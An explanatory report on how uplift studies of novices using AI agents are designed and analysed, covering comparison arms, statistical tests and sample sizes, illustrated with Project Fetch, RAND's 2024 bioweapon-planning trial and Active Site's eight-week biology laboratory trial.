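# Comparison groups in studies of novices using AI agents: internet-only, expert and agent-alone baselines

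## Novices, agents and the comparison groups of an uplift study

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers set a task, give one group of participants the system, give a comparable group everything except the system, and take the difference between their results as the uplift. AI developers and governments run these studies largely to judge risk, especially whether a model would help people with no relevant training carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The method dates from a time when language models mostly answered questions. Many now work as agents that do the task themselves, so the difference between the groups does not show how much the participants contributed to it.

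Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day experiment in which eight of the company's employees, none with much experience of robots, tried to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The organisers randomly split them into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, Anthropic's language model, while the other could use only the internet. Both teams connected to the robot's camera and its laser sensor, wrote a program to steer it and tracked its position. Those four steps took the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361, even though the organisers gave the slower team a hint about the connection. Only the team with Claude got as far as writing a program that could detect the ball.

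Novices with an AI system finished a task that novices with a search engine did not. We can't tell from the two teams' results alone whether Claude helped the novices or did the job for them. But Anthropic's staff had tested Claude Opus 4.1, the current model at the time, by itself beforehand, and it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. People and the model together therefore got further than either did alone.

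*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second phase, within a year of the first, in which a researcher connected a laptop to the robot, typed an opening prompt, approved commands and left the rest to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. Over three runs, the model averaged under ten minutes for the four steps that had taken the human teams three and six hours. It also wrote the ball-spotting program. A team of novices using that model would presumably beat an internet-only team by hours while contributing almost nothing themselves. However, the second phase had no human team, so it did not measure whether novices would speed Opus 4.7 up or slow it down. Neither the novices with Claude nor Opus 4.7 alone completed the last step, a program that makes the robot bring the ball back unaided, but a researcher with more robotics experience got it to work.

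### Advice and execution

"Uplift", the term still in use, here means the difference in performance between people with an AI system and comparable people without it. That difference can be zero or negative, but "uplift" suggests improvement, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such studies, prefers the neutral term "treatment effect".

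A novice is a participant without training in the task's field. The people in Project Fetch were novices at robotics, but they were also researchers and engineers who used Claude every day. Anthropic expected that people less familiar with AI would show a narrower gap between working with and without Claude, partly because they would need time to learn the tool and partly because they would feel less lost without it. Readers therefore need to know a study's entry criteria to interpret its results for novices.

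In this report, a chatbot is a language model that only answers the user, while an agent carries out steps itself by running code, using tools, checking the results and deciding what to do next. A person using a chatbot has to know what to ask, notice when a reply is wrong, and act on the reply themselves. A novice can fail at any of these points, so a novice's score with a chatbot reflects the person's limits as well as the model's. A person using an agent may only need to state the goal.

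When a novice uses an agent, success is no longer evidence that the novice understands the task. Participants on both teams in Project Fetch guessed that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz on the robot's software library, although it had got less done. This should not reassure anyone worried about misuse, because an attacker does not need that understanding. Participants can also make the result worse. At one point, people on the team with Claude made an arithmetic mistake and told their robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

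In most tasks, an agent can carry out some steps and only advise on others. Ilie and colleagues left out the step that used the robot's hand-held controller because they could not ask Claude to operate it. Similarly, an agent that can write analysis code cannot handle a test tube. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that agents able to operate specialist biology software make that software accessible to less experienced people, though they add that a more precise claim would need a study with control and treatment groups.

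### Five comparison groups

Researchers call each comparison group in a trial an arm. Five of them matter when the AI system is an agent.

| Arm | Who acts | With what help | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-only | Novices | Ordinary web access, no language model | What can untrained people do already? |
| Novice-plus-agent | Novices and the agent they direct | The agent, plus the web | What can untrained people get done with the agent? |
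| Agent-alone | The AI system | Its own tools; no participant steers it | How much of the result needs no participant at all? |
| Expert | Trained practitioners | Their usual tools, no AI | What does training achieve on this task? |
| Expert-plus-agent | Trained practitioners and the agent they direct | The agent, plus their usual tools | Does training still add anything once people have the agent? |

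The top two rows are enough to calculate uplift, and for years that was the standard design. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. Fifteen were randomised trials that compared access to a language model with a control condition. The median study had 110 participants.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that a study needs at least three arms: people alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. Project Fetch illustrates their reason for including the AI-alone arm, which is that researchers otherwise cannot tell real collaboration from a person merely passing on the model's output. The AI-alone arm also lets researchers check whether the person and the AI together outperform either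 one alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy.

Their minimum includes no experts, which seems a real gap for risk assessment. Suppose novices with an agent score twice as high as novices without one. That result is of little use for judging risk without knowing whether the higher score is anywhere near a competent practitioner's, and whether a practitioner's level is enough to do damage. The expert arm shows the first, but the second has to come from knowledge of the task.

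Unlike the other four arms, the agent-alone arm has no participants to recruit or randomise, so researchers run the model several times and look at the spread of results, as Ilie and colleagues did with three runs. The agent is also alone only to a degree, since somebody chose the task, wrote the first prompt, connected the hardware and approved the commands. How well they did this affects the score. Evaluators use the term elicitation for getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, time and repeated attempts. Poor elicitation in this arm makes the human participants in the other arms look more useful than they were, while unreported help from an expert makes them look less useful.

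### Marginal risk and the internet as a baseline

Uplift studies test novices, even though trained people are more dangerous, because AI could increase the number of people capable of an attack. Few people have the skills needed for a serious biological or cyber attack, and few of them want to use those skills that way. If an AI system can substitute for training, the pool of capable attackers grows to include anyone with the motive and an account. Experiments on novices test for that directly, while experiments on experts test whether people who are already capable could do worse things, or do them faster.

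Uplift studies include an internet-only group because much dangerous information is already public. A chatbot's reply can look alarming but contain nothing that a library or search engine would not have provided. In a 2024 comment to the US standards agency NIST, CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, defined marginal risk as the risk of deploying a model, or of releasing the files needed to run it, beyond the risk from models already available and from existing technology such as search engines and Wikipedia. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same subtraction in their definition of harmful uplift. They criticise reports on red-teaming (exercises in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model) because these usually show only that a model will produce something harmful and rarely compare it with what was already available.

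CITP's definition contains two baselines, which can produce different results. An internet-only arm has no language model, so it measures what AI as a whole adds to the older web. This is the right quantity for judging how much the world has changed. A company deciding whether to release its next model might care more about what that model adds to those the public can already use. Uplift can be large over the internet but small over last year's agent, and most trials with a single control arm cannot separate the two.

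It is also getting harder to keep AI help out of the control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines now have AI built in and that AI-written text is spreading across the web, so even participants who obey the rules may receive some AI help. Anthropic has responded by limiting controls to 2023-level online resources. Participants can also break the rules, for example by using a commercial chatbot in the evening during a study that runs for several days. Where the AI helps, either kind of exposure raises the control group's score and makes the measured uplift too small.

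### An early trial and how to read it

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the US research organisation RAND, already used much of this design. Twelve main teams of three researchers played malicious groups, and each planned a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two chatbots. Teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Specialists in biology and security scored each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale. Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant, and no plan reached the band labelled satisfactory. The study used models from summer 2023, and both models and results have changed since. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase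 Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also for RAND, took the opposite view.

Mouton and colleagues chose at random which teams got a model, which allows a causal conclusion. If people choose for themselves whether to use AI, keen or skilled people may choose differently from the rest, and their scores would differ anyway. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and these shrink as the groups grow. With a dozen teams, the chance differences had not shrunk much. Mouton and colleagues thought that who was on a team probably mattered far more than whether it had a model. Project Fetch is weaker still on this count because its eight people formed only two teams, so one unusually good or unlucky team could account for much of the result.

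Analysts normally compare groups as they were randomly assigned, whether or not participants used what they received. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis, and it measures the effect of being *offered* the system. In the RAND study, that differed from the effect of using it, because one of the two chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its teams fell back on the web. Safeguards, which include such refusals as well as filters and account controls, are meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The result therefore describes the models with their safeguards working, and is weaker evidence of what information they could provide without them.

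The study's finding of "no significant difference" does not show that the true difference is zero. Its p-value was 0.64, which means that if access to a model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. A 95% confidence interval is more informative because it gives a range of effects compatible with the data, constructed so that, over many repetitions of a study, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. The twelve scores that Mouton and colleagues print give an interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. The models might therefore have made plans more than a point worse, or most of a point better, on a scale where the average plan scored about three and a half. Vaccaro and colleagues want anyone who claims safety from a null result to set the largest tolerable effect in advance, and then show that the data exclude anything larger.

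The RAND teams were not really novices either, since the suggested make-up included at least one person with relevant experience in biology and another with experience of language models. Mouton and colleagues added two teams with little experience of either and gave both a chatbot. These teams' plans ranked last and third from last of all fifteen. But no equally inexperienced team worked with the internet alone, so we can't tell how much, if at all, the chatbots helped these two.

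All the trials so far use between-subjects designs, in which each person works in one condition and the analyst compares different people. In a within-subjects design, each person works in every condition and serves as their own comparison. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, a 2025 paper on AI guidance for physical tasks, used this design. Twelve participants did the same task three times, once unassisted, once with paper instructions and once with an AI agent, and the researchers randomly assigned them to the six possible orders. This removes differences in talent between groups, which is especially helpful when there are few participants. However, someone who has just followed an agent through a task brings that experience to the unassisted attempt. Varying the order spreads this effect across conditions but doesn't remove it. Using a different task each time reduces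 the carry-over, but then the tasks have to be equally hard.

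## What each comparison measures, with worked numbers

Every uplift study produces a success rate for each arm, and its conclusions come from the differences between those rates. N is the success rate of novices with only the internet, NA of novices with the agent, A of the agent alone, E of experts without AI, and EA of experts with the agent. On an invented task, suppose N is 10%, E is 50% and NA is 50%.

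Uplift is NA − N, here 40 percentage points. Novices without AI also trailed experts by 40 points, so the share of the expert gap closed, (NA − N) / (E − N), is 100%. From these numbers, it would be fair to report that the agent lets untrained people perform like experts.

But neither number involves A, the agent's success rate when it runs alone. That rate might be 48%, which would make the human contribution, NA − A, 2 points, or it might be 5%, which would make it 45 points.

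| Contrast | Formula | If A = 48% | If A = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | NA − N | 40 points | 40 points |
| Share of the expert gap closed | (NA − N) / (E − N) | 100% | 100% |
| Human contribution | NA − A | 2 points | 45 points |

If A is 48%, the agent did the work and the novices contributed almost nothing. Somebody with no skill could start the agent and leave it to run, or start a hundred copies. If A is 5%, the agent alone does worse than novices with a search engine, so the pair's result depended on the novice. Perhaps the novices noticed when the agent had gone wrong, or did a step it couldn't. It matters which they did, because a skill that only a few novices have is more of a barrier than one they all have. We can't tell from the averages, but we might from logs of the sessions.

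When A is 5%, removing the person lowers the pair's result from 50% to 5%, a drop of 45 points, and removing the agent lowers it to 10%, a drop of 40. The two drops add up to 85 points, more than the 50% the pair achieved, so the human contribution can't be read as the person's share of the credit. Synergy, as Vaccaro and colleagues use the term, is NA minus the higher of N and A. This is 40 points when A is 5%, but only 2 when A is 48%.

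### Experts with the agent

Many experts now use AI, so two more comparisons include experts who have the agent. Expert uplift, EA − E, measures how much the agent helps experts. The remaining value of expertise, EA − NA, measures how much better experts do than novices when both have the agent.

If novices with the agent (NA) and experts without it (E) both score 50%, expert uplift (EA − E) equals the remaining value of expertise (EA − NA). When experts with the agent (EA) score 75%, both contrasts are 25 points, so novices with the agent match unaided experts but still trail experts who have it. When EA is 52%, both are 2 points, and training hardly matters for getting this task done. The two contrasts differ when NA and E differ. If NA were 70% and EA 75%, expert uplift would still be 25 points, but the remaining value of expertise would be 5.

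A 25-point lead for experts over novices may offer little reassurance about misuse. If a thousand novices and one expert each tried once, the novices would account for nearly all the successes.

Some published human baselines that look like E are closer to EA. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which AI systems build other AI agents, two people attempted each task under conditions close to the agent's, with a soft limit of four hours and the same scoring, but they could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. On most tasks the agent trailed the stronger of the two human attempts. This suggests that people with an AI assistant can still beat an AI system working alone, but it does not show how people without one would perform.

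### Patterns across the arms

Together, the five rates can form patterns like these, again with invented numbers. The interpretations apply when the differences are too large to be due to chance.

| N | NA | A | E | EA | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 52% | The agent does the work, and neither novices nor experts add much. |
| 10% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 75% | Novices add little to the agent, but experts add a lot. |
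| 10% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 75% | The agent is a tool that needs a person, and a trained person gets more out of it. |
| 10% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 60% | The agent does better without people, including experts. |
| 10% | 12% | 60% | 50% | 65% | The agent is capable, but novices can't or don't use it well, or safeguards stop them. |
| 10% | 12% | 5% | 50% | 75% | Only people who already know the field benefit. |
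| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | The task doesn't separate trained from untrained people, so matching experts means nothing. |

When A is above NA, the human contribution is negative, as in the fourth row, where it is −30 points. An ordinary two-arm trial would report an uplift of 40 points, which correctly measures what these novices gained but understates what the agent makes possible, since a novice who learned to let it work without intervening would gain 70. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that models alone often outperformed novices using them as chatbots.

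Although the fifth row shows only 2 points of uplift, it would worry a risk assessor because whatever held the novices back might be easy to remove. With practice or a better interface, they might reach 60% without a new model.

The share of the expert gap closed is probably the easiest of these contrasts to misuse. It is the uplift divided by the difference between expert and novice scores, so 0% means no uplift and 100% means expert level. When that difference is small, the percentage can become very large. If experts score 12% and novices 10%, an uplift of 4 points closes 200% of the gap. Other fields use the same fraction. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it as "performance gap recovered", a measure of how close a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels comes to one trained on correct labels.

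This fraction is also very imprecise in small studies. Suppose each arm has 20 people, and 2 novices without the agent, 10 novices with it and 10 experts succeed. The estimate is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 38% to 260%, using Fieller's method, a standard one for ratios. A study that reports this fraction should also report the three success rates.

### When a match with experts is really a match

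In the same small study, 10 of 20 novices with the agent succeeded, as did 10 of 20 experts. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −31 to +31 percentage points, so this result, like the RAND trial's null result, doesn't show that the groups are equal.

"No significant difference from experts" is easier to report when a study is smaller. People in medicine also treat such results as proof of a match. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a systematic review, found that 7 of 16 articles argued for non-inferiority mainly from a non-significant result on a difference test.

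In a non-inferiority test, researchers decide in advance how far novices with the agent can score below experts and still count as good enough. If this margin is 10 points and the whole confidence interval for NA − E lies above −10 points, they can conclude that the novices are not worse than experts by more than the margin. An equivalence test also rules out the novices being better by more than the margin, which is seldom the concern in a risk assessment.

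This takes far more people than showing uplift does. Julious and Campbell (2012), in *Tutorial in Biostatistics*, give formulas for both cases. To detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. Squaring their sum gives 7.85. For N = 10% and NA = 50%:

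n = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.40² = 7.85 × 0.34 / 0.16 ≈ 17 people per arm

For non-inferiority, the margin replaces the difference on the bottom if the true rates are equal. With both groups at 50% and a margin of 10 points:

n = 7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.10² = 7.85 × 0.50 / 0.01 ≈ 393 people per arm

Most of the increase comes from squaring 0.10 instead of 0.40, which alone multiplies the sample by 16. Both results are approximations, and the smaller one is rougher. A formula from Julious and Campbell gives 20 per arm instead of 17. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel claims about AI, which would raise the 17 to 29. Readers can try other rates with Sealed Envelope's free online *Power (sample size) calculators*.

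The larger number is also sensitive to the assumed success rate and the margin. Showing non-inferiority takes about 613 people per arm if novices with the agent actually succeed 48% of the time rather than 50%, but only 273 if they succeed 52% of the time. At 50%, halving the margin to 5 points raises the number to about 1,570.

Hardly any uplift study could recruit 393 experts. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had settled for law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Most reports that novices with AI "match" experts will therefore rest on wide confidence intervals. Showing that novices with the agent beat experts is much easier if the margin is large. Detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 50% takes 17 people per arm, the same as for 10% and 50%.

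#### The margin and the internet-only arm

A 10-point margin seems reasonable when experts score 50% and internet-only novices 10%. If experts scored 15%, the same margin would be absurd, because novices with no AI would count as non-inferior to experts. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) describes a common guideline for treatments, which limits the margin to half of a cautious estimate of the standard treatment's advantage over a basic control. If experts lead novices by 40 points, that permits a margin of up to 20, and the required sample size falls to about 99 per arm. No formula can determine whether performance 20 points below expert level is still dangerous, because that depends on the task.

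A study that compares AI-assisted novices with experts still needs an internet-only arm. Tang, Yu and Tang (2014), in *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials*, discuss assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. In their design, the new treatment must beat a placebo and come within a set margin of the standard treatment, which must itself beat the placebo by more than that margin. For an uplift study, this means showing that experts outperform internet-only novices by more than the margin. Otherwise, all three groups might score alike because the task needs no expertise.

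Tang and colleagues also set the margin as a fraction of the gap between the standard treatment and the placebo, so their test shows whether the new treatment keeps at least a chosen proportion of the standard treatment's advantage. In studies of novices, that proportion is the share of the expert gap closed. Reporting "at least 75% of the gap" is more useful than reporting an estimate of 100% with no interval. In the invented example, closing 75% of the gap corresponds to the 10-point margin.

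Sloppy execution is a particular danger when comparing novices with experts. Axelsson points out that badly delivered treatments tend to look alike, which biases a trial towards non-inferiority. If experts have to use unfamiliar software or finish in half the normal time, E drops and novices with the agent seem more expert than they are. In an ordinary uplift trial, sloppy execution usually makes the study underestimate uplift, because novices who can't get the agent to run score like novices without it.

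Axelsson also warns that in a chain of comparisons, treatment C may be non-inferior to B, and B to A, while C is clearly worse than A. Similarly, if an AI developer compares each model only with the last one and tolerates 8 extra points of uplift each time, five releases could take novices from 10% to 50%. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this kind of gradual change in the reference point a "boiling frog" problem.

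### Ratios, ceilings and floors

Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, either of success rates or of odds, and readers easily confuse the two. If the success rate rises from 10% to 50%, the ratio of success rates is 5. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rise from 1/9 to 1, so the odds ratio is 9. Both ratios describe the same increase of 40 percentage points. The odds ratio sounds much more impressive, but it does not mean there were nine times as many successes.

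*Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 288 medical trials from five leading journals. Of the 193 with a yes-or-no main outcome, 24 gave an odds ratio for it, none with a warning against treating it as a ratio of rates. In one experiment on drug labels, 11 of 14 doctors made a dosing error with one label and 3 of 14 did with the other. The odds ratio was 13.4, while the ratio of error rates was 3.7. Researchers still use odds ratios partly because logistic regression, a common method of adjusting yes-or-no results for differences between participants, produces them.

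A reader who knows the control group's success rate, N, can convert the odds ratio into the ratio of success rates by dividing it by (1 − N + N × odds ratio). In the example, that gives 9 / (0.9 + 0.9) = 5. The two ratios are close when success is rare in both groups and differ more as success becomes common.

Zhang and colleagues write that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, but label the confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio interval. The accuracies they report, about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, differ by a factor of about 3.5, so 4.16 is presumably the odds ratio. The uplift is large either way, but a more sober description is that accuracy was about 12 percentage points higher with models and still below 20%.

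Task difficulty can distort any of these measures. Suppose the researchers set an easier version of the invented task, and N is 90%, NA 98%, A 96%, E 97% and EA 99%. Uplift shrinks to 8 points and the remaining value of expertise to 1, although the people and the agent are the same. This is called a ceiling effect, and it happens because scores near 100% have little room to rise. The odds ratio for uplift is still 5.4, which is a reason to use it. A very hard version produces a floor effect. If everyone scores between 0% and 3%, an agent that helps novices complete nine-tenths of the task looks as useless as one that doesn't help at all.

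Piloting the task on a few people from each arm should catch the worst cases. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends making a laboratory task harder where necessary by adding constraints such as limited time or mislabelled samples, which control participants may struggle to diagnose. However, the result then depends on obstacles the researchers invented. To address floor effects, some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees favoured scoring the separate steps of a long task. Partial scores measure progress, but a novice who completes nine steps out of ten may still not have a working result.

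### What the arms must share

A difference between two arms measures the effect of the agent, or of the person, only if everything else is the same. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), both groups used laptops and phones supplied by the study and attended the laboratory in four-hour sessions, five days a week, for eight weeks. Firewalls blocked the internet-only group from all known language-model tools. By design, the other group also received training in using language models, so its uplift is the effect of access plus training.

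Groups can also differ in less obvious ways. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off, because otherwise a better layout could account for the difference in results. It also recommends logging participants' active time, since access to AI may make them try harder. Studies have to score every group the same way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that incentives can dramatically affect performance. For example, an expert on a flat fee might stop at a decent answer while a novice with a bonus keeps going.

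The time limit can even reverse a ranking. *PaperBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce published AI research and gave people the same papers and nearly the same instructions. Over a 36-hour run, o1, a model now long outdated, led early but mostly stopped improving after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were reading, and overtook it after 24 hours. With a ten-hour limit, the study would have found that the agent beat the people.

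An agent and an expert can't be given equal time, money and attempts all at once. If an agent finishes a run in ten minutes for a few dollars and an expert needs a day, equal time allows the agent dozens of runs, while equal attempts give the expert far more time and money. It makes sense to cap whatever would limit a real attacker, such as money or the number of tries before somebody notices. If that limit is unclear, researchers can report results under two budgets, which takes little extra time or money for the agent-alone arm.

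Zhang and colleagues' comparisons are uneven in this respect. The novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the most involved tasks. On the tests that included an expert arm, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the models working alone got one plain prompt with no examples. Both choices probably lowered the scores the novices were compared with.

The model can also change. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees was preparing a cybersecurity study when the model began refusing far more requests after an update, and there was no way to get the earlier version back. If an update reaches everyone in the novice-plus-agent arm together, the study still measures the effect of a changing product. The estimate of the human contribution can be distorted more, because the novice-plus-agent and agent-alone arms may use different versions. Suppose novices scored 50% with a spring version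 that would have scored 48% alone, and the researchers ran the agent-alone arm in autumn on a successor that scores 80%. They would report that people lowered the agent's score by 30 percentage points, when people had raised it by 2.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Julious and Campbell use the same arithmetic to show that a side effect affecting 1% of patients has a 63% chance of appearing at least once among 100 patients.

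This can change the interpretation of the first example. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts, which matches the pair and eliminates the human contribution of 45 points. Repeated attempts can also go unnoticed. A novice who spends a day with an agent may run it ten times, and the researchers may record only a single success. If each run has a 20% chance of success, ten runs have an 89% chance of at least one. Compared with a single agent run, the novice may then appear to have contributed 69 points, even if they only restarted the agent.

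The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the operator can recognise success. Attempts are often not independent. An average of 20% might mean that the agent has a one-in-five chance on every task, or that it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never the others, in which case repetition adds nothing. Recognising success can also be hard. Someone breaking into an account can see whether it opened, but ten designs for a molecule may all look equally plausible to a novice, and picking one at random gives the original 20% chance. An expert might spot the good one, which would raise EA. The novice could test all ten, but that may be slow, use up scarce materials or attract attention.

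Running an agent 1,000 times narrows the 95% confidence interval for A to about ±3 points, but those runs show only how one model varies with one set of prompts and tools. They don't show how a different model or a better prompt would perform, whereas recruiting more novices does show how novices differ. More agent runs also can't make up for having few novices. With 20 novices using the agent, the interval for the human contribution stays at about ±22 points however often the agent runs alone. That is precise enough to show that the pair needed the person when A is 5%, but far too imprecise to show that the person added nothing when A is 48%. Ruling out a contribution of 10 points or more would take roughly 200 novices, even if the true contribution were zero and A were known exactly.

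When researchers test several models alone and pick the best after seeing the results, they tend to overstate how well the agent does without a human. Suppose five models each have a true success rate of 48% and are run 20 times. By luck alone, the best of the five will score around 60% on average. If the researchers use that score as A, a pair that scores 50% seems to have a human contribution of −10 points, when the true figure is +2. They can avoid this by naming the model in advance, or by choosing it on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. Averaging all the models doesn't fully solve the problem, because a real user might know from public rankings which one to choose. Zhang and colleagues report both the average and the best model's scores, which were 10.7% and 21.1% on one of their tests.

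A study's choice of which runs to count can also bias the comparison. *AppSci-Bench* compares each human attempt with the mean of three successful agent builds. If failed builds were excluded, the agent's average is higher than a user should expect from a single try. Comparing the agent with the stronger of two human attempts similarly favours the humans.

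## Randomised trials against people who have only the internet

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a US research nonprofit, put 153 novices in a biology laboratory for eight weeks. It gave 77 of them chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. Four people with chatbots completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them. Many experts had expected AI to help far more. The trial was the largest and longest of its kind, but it had no expert arm and no agent-alone arm, so it is a good test of how much a careful two-arm comparison can establish.

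### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* only included people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques involved. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. Many of them knew some biology, so a random member of the public might have done worse in either group.

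The five tasks model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic code. Participants were told what to produce but not how, and staff gave them no technical help. They had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock list that included things they didn't need, and unlimited attempts. The people who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

To keep AI away from the control group, the researchers blocked language-model tools, including the AI summaries that search engines show above their results, on each device and on the network. They also blocked email and messaging, let participants read discussion forums but not post on them, and banned study at home. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 internet-only participants said they had used AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions.

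Everyone took the same four-hour course in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. Both groups therefore had the training that the paper lists as part of the AI condition, and the difference between them reflects only access to the models. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to catch dangerous requests, so refusals explain less of the result than they did in RAND's 2024 trial.

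Active Site gives these completion rates:

| Task | Chatbots plus internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The researchers chose the last row in advance as their main result, because someone who fails any of the core tasks ends up without a virus. The groups differ by about one person in that row. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift, calculated from the counts, is roughly −10 to +7 percentage points.

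Before the trial, the researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The result excludes gains that large in percentage points, but not as a ratio. The forecasters expected success to become 2.25 times as common, which is within the confidence interval for the ratio of success rates (0.24 to 2.62). So few people finished that one or two more successes would have changed the ratio a lot. If chatbots had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

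The clearest difference on a single task was in growing cells, with a p-value of 0.059 on a one-sided test. Such a test counts only an advantage for AI as evidence, and is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant, with 80% of those with chatbots succeeding against 63% of those with only the internet. But people don't drop out at random, so analysing only those who stayed loses some of the protection of random assignment. People with chatbots also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

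#### The 1.42-fold estimate and the separate steps

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers also fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. It treats the effects of AI on the tasks as related but not identical, so each task's estimate uses some information from the others, and it accounts for differences in participants' ability. The model predicts that chatbots would make success 1.42 times as common on a typical new task of this sort. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62.

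The 1.42-fold improvement is a pooled estimate from a model, which is much weaker evidence than an observed 42% improvement. The raw ratio on the trial's main outcome was 0.79. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the results, although the alternative models they tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates. Under the model, the probability of any benefit is about 86%. The top of the interval is probably the most useful part for a risk assessment, because it suggests that a threefold improvement from mid-2025 chatbots is unlikely.

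The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The chatbot group was ahead on all but one, the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's own summary divides the work differently and counts 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 22 independent tests would provide, because nobody can reach a later step of a task without passing the earlier ones. A few extra people who get started will therefore raise the count at several steps in a row. A model that accounts for the order of the steps puts the probability that chatbots helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

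The chatbots seem to have helped people start and make progress, but not to have helped many more of them finish. Participants with chatbots sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the last week, people with chatbots had become less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while people without them had become more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users, but people chose how much to use the chatbots, so this is weak evidence about whether heavier use helped.

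A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a result more favourable to AI, but it is too small to be strong evidence against this. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the web, and five had only the web. Three people with o1 and one without it finished on their first attempt. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that favourable to AI about a quarter of the time. The paper gives totals of four with o1 and three without it after a second attempt, but its account of the internet-only group's attempts adds up to two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so neither total shows what novices could have done without expert help.

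### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

Some people thought Active Site's result confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice and a chatbot can't pass on in text. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. The success rates fit both explanations. If the obstacle is tacit knowledge, better models may not help novices much, but if it is bad advice from the models, the result may already be out of date.

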